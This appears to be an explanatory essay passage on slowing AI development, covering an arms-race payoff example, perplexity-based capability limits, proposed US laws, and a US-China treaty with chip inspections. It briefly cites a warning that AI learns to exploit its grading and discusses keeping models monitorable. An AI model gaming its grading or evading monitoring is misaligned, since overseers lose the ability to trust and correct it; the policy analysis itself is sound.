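People often compare AI development to an arms race, in which each side has to go faster because the other will. Grace objects that the comparison fails if the winner is likely to die along with everyone else. In that case, going faster is not even in a developer's own interest.

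A made-up example shows when this objection works. Two equally capable companies each value winning safely at 10 points, seeing the other win safely at 4, and a catastrophe at 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A company that races always beats a careful one but builds a riskier system. The table shows one company's average points.

| Risk from a rushed system | Company's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
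|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Be careful | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 20% | Race | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 40% | Be careful | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 40% | Race | 6.0 | 4.2 |

In this example, at a 20% risk, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. An agreement to be careful would then need penalties, because each company would gain by cheating. At a 40% risk, a company does best to be careful as long as it trusts its rival to be careful too. Racing stops being the better choice regardless of what the rival does at a risk of 37%.

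Grace's argument therefore depends on developers believing that the risk is high. It also does not remove the need for checks, because even at 40% a company that expects its rival to race should race too. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, describe a similar problem in *People must remain in control of the future*. They complain that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and say the September pause had "a real competitive cost".

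### Limits by agreement or by law

Altman and Brockman proposed a solution in the same essay, on 30 November. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

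Such limits need a common measure of capability. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, alongside other tests. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an earlier essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, and the test contains N pieces, then:

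perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

Pachocki concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not measure the gains from letting a model reason step by step, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

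Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. But perplexity misses some kinds of improvement, so a company could obey a limit on it while using more reinforcement learning to make its models much better at pursuing goals. Christiano's warning about AI that learns to exploit its grading applies to this sort of training.

Amodei has outlined legislation that would require independent testing and let the authorities block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). It might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

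Suppose a laboratory produces a new generation of models every six months. If it could do no useful development during a 90-day wait, each generation would take about nine months and progress would slow by a third. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models. But the effect would grow as AI did more of the work, which is when people would most need time to check it.

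Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the wider strategy of setting a good example while leading the field, because Anthropic's presence there also encourages others to race. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence.

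Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, but President Trump rejected it. American voters are more favourable to a slowdown. Wiblin cites figures showing that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly.

The new Congress could still struggle to pass a strong law. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have at least 56 and 250, so they would need up to 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House. Wiblin expects more agreement on narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train stronger ones.

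### The case for prohibition

Only an international agreement could bind every leading developer for years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose one led by the United States and China. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could proceed without catastrophic risk, while people kept access to safe existing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban because they expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Someone less pessimistic could also support a ban if they thought safety research needed ten or twenty years, since a pause of a few months would then be too short.

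An agreement that covered military projects would also avoid some of the problems of a national moratorium. Bostrom accepts that effective checks on all new frontier systems might prevent work from moving to the armed forces. His main worries are that a global ban could become permanent and that its enforcement could become oppressive.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for enforcement. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look* that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises.

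Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how each country could check on the other. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow every new chip. Customer records and the electricity use of large data centres would reveal most existing ones. The two governments would then move the chips to approved data centres that both could inspect. The plan estimates that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips.

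A secret project with only the remaining 1.5% of a country's chips would be seriously handicapped. A calculation that takes one month on all the country's chips would take more than five years on 1.5% of them. The authors estimate that such a project would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But if the computation needed for a given capability kept halving every seven months, after about three and a half years the hidden chips could do what the whole stock could do at the start. The plan therefore also tries to slow improvements in algorithms.

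In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, some readers doubt that this would be enough. One argues that researchers could discover and publish a method so efficient that dangerous AI would run on modest hardware. This reader would restrict who can learn about advanced methods, as governments do with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replies that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant points out that if only the two governments knew the method, each could use it without the other finding out.

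A contributor to the project would rather heavily restrict the supply of chips, thereby slowing progress in algorithms, which might gain 15 to 30 years. This would also leave less hardware available for a sudden jump after an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms than in *AI 2040*, where the stock of chips keeps growing.

Even a successful agreement might not last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons lapsed in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. For this reason, the plan raises the permitted level of AI capability in steps instead of simply stopping development. It then pauses in the 2030s, when AI would be about as capable as the best human experts and would do safety research under close guard. If the agreement collapsed after ten years without such research, countries would resume the race with more computing power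 and little extra safety.

Technology would still advance rapidly under the plan. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. People who expect AI to have modest effects would see little need for such a treaty, but those who expect changes on this scale could accept a long delay and still get many of the benefits.

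The United States and China have taken only small steps towards joint restraint. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither step limits what anyone may train, but a working channel could make later inspections easier to negotiate. Neither president welcomed Amodei's call that month for a slowdown, and Xi called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Romero. Astral Codex Ten points out that China might be more open to a treaty that bound both countries, because it is behind and would gain from being kept level with the United States.

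The strongest argument for prohibition is that no other kind of pause could last long enough if making AI safe takes a long time. The argument is weaker if people can make AI safe within a few years or if other dangers are growing quickly. It also depends on governments doing something they have never done, and on starting while dangerous training still needs enormous data centres.

### What each approach needs

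A long slowdown requires restraint from everyone near the frontier. They need an agreed measure of progress and ways to detect and penalize cheating. They also need to decide in advance what would justify starting again. Otherwise, the pause may end too early or never end.

Speeding up protection requires much less agreement. Someone has to pay for the work, capable people have to do it, and hospitals, companies or governments have to use the result, but none of them needs the consent of China or a rival company.

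A developer can also change the order of work inside its own laboratory. When OpenAI was moving projects to more secure computer systems in August, it moved safety and alignment work first. Anthropic has gone further by promising not to use each new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training, though staff may use it for alignment, security and safety work. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, safety researchers would have a better assistant than their colleagues in capability research for eight weeks of it.

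This requires no agreement with competitors and far less sacrifice than a long pause. But it depends on separating safety research from capability research honestly, and Anthropic decides for itself which is which. A method that makes a model follow instructions better, for example, could count as either.
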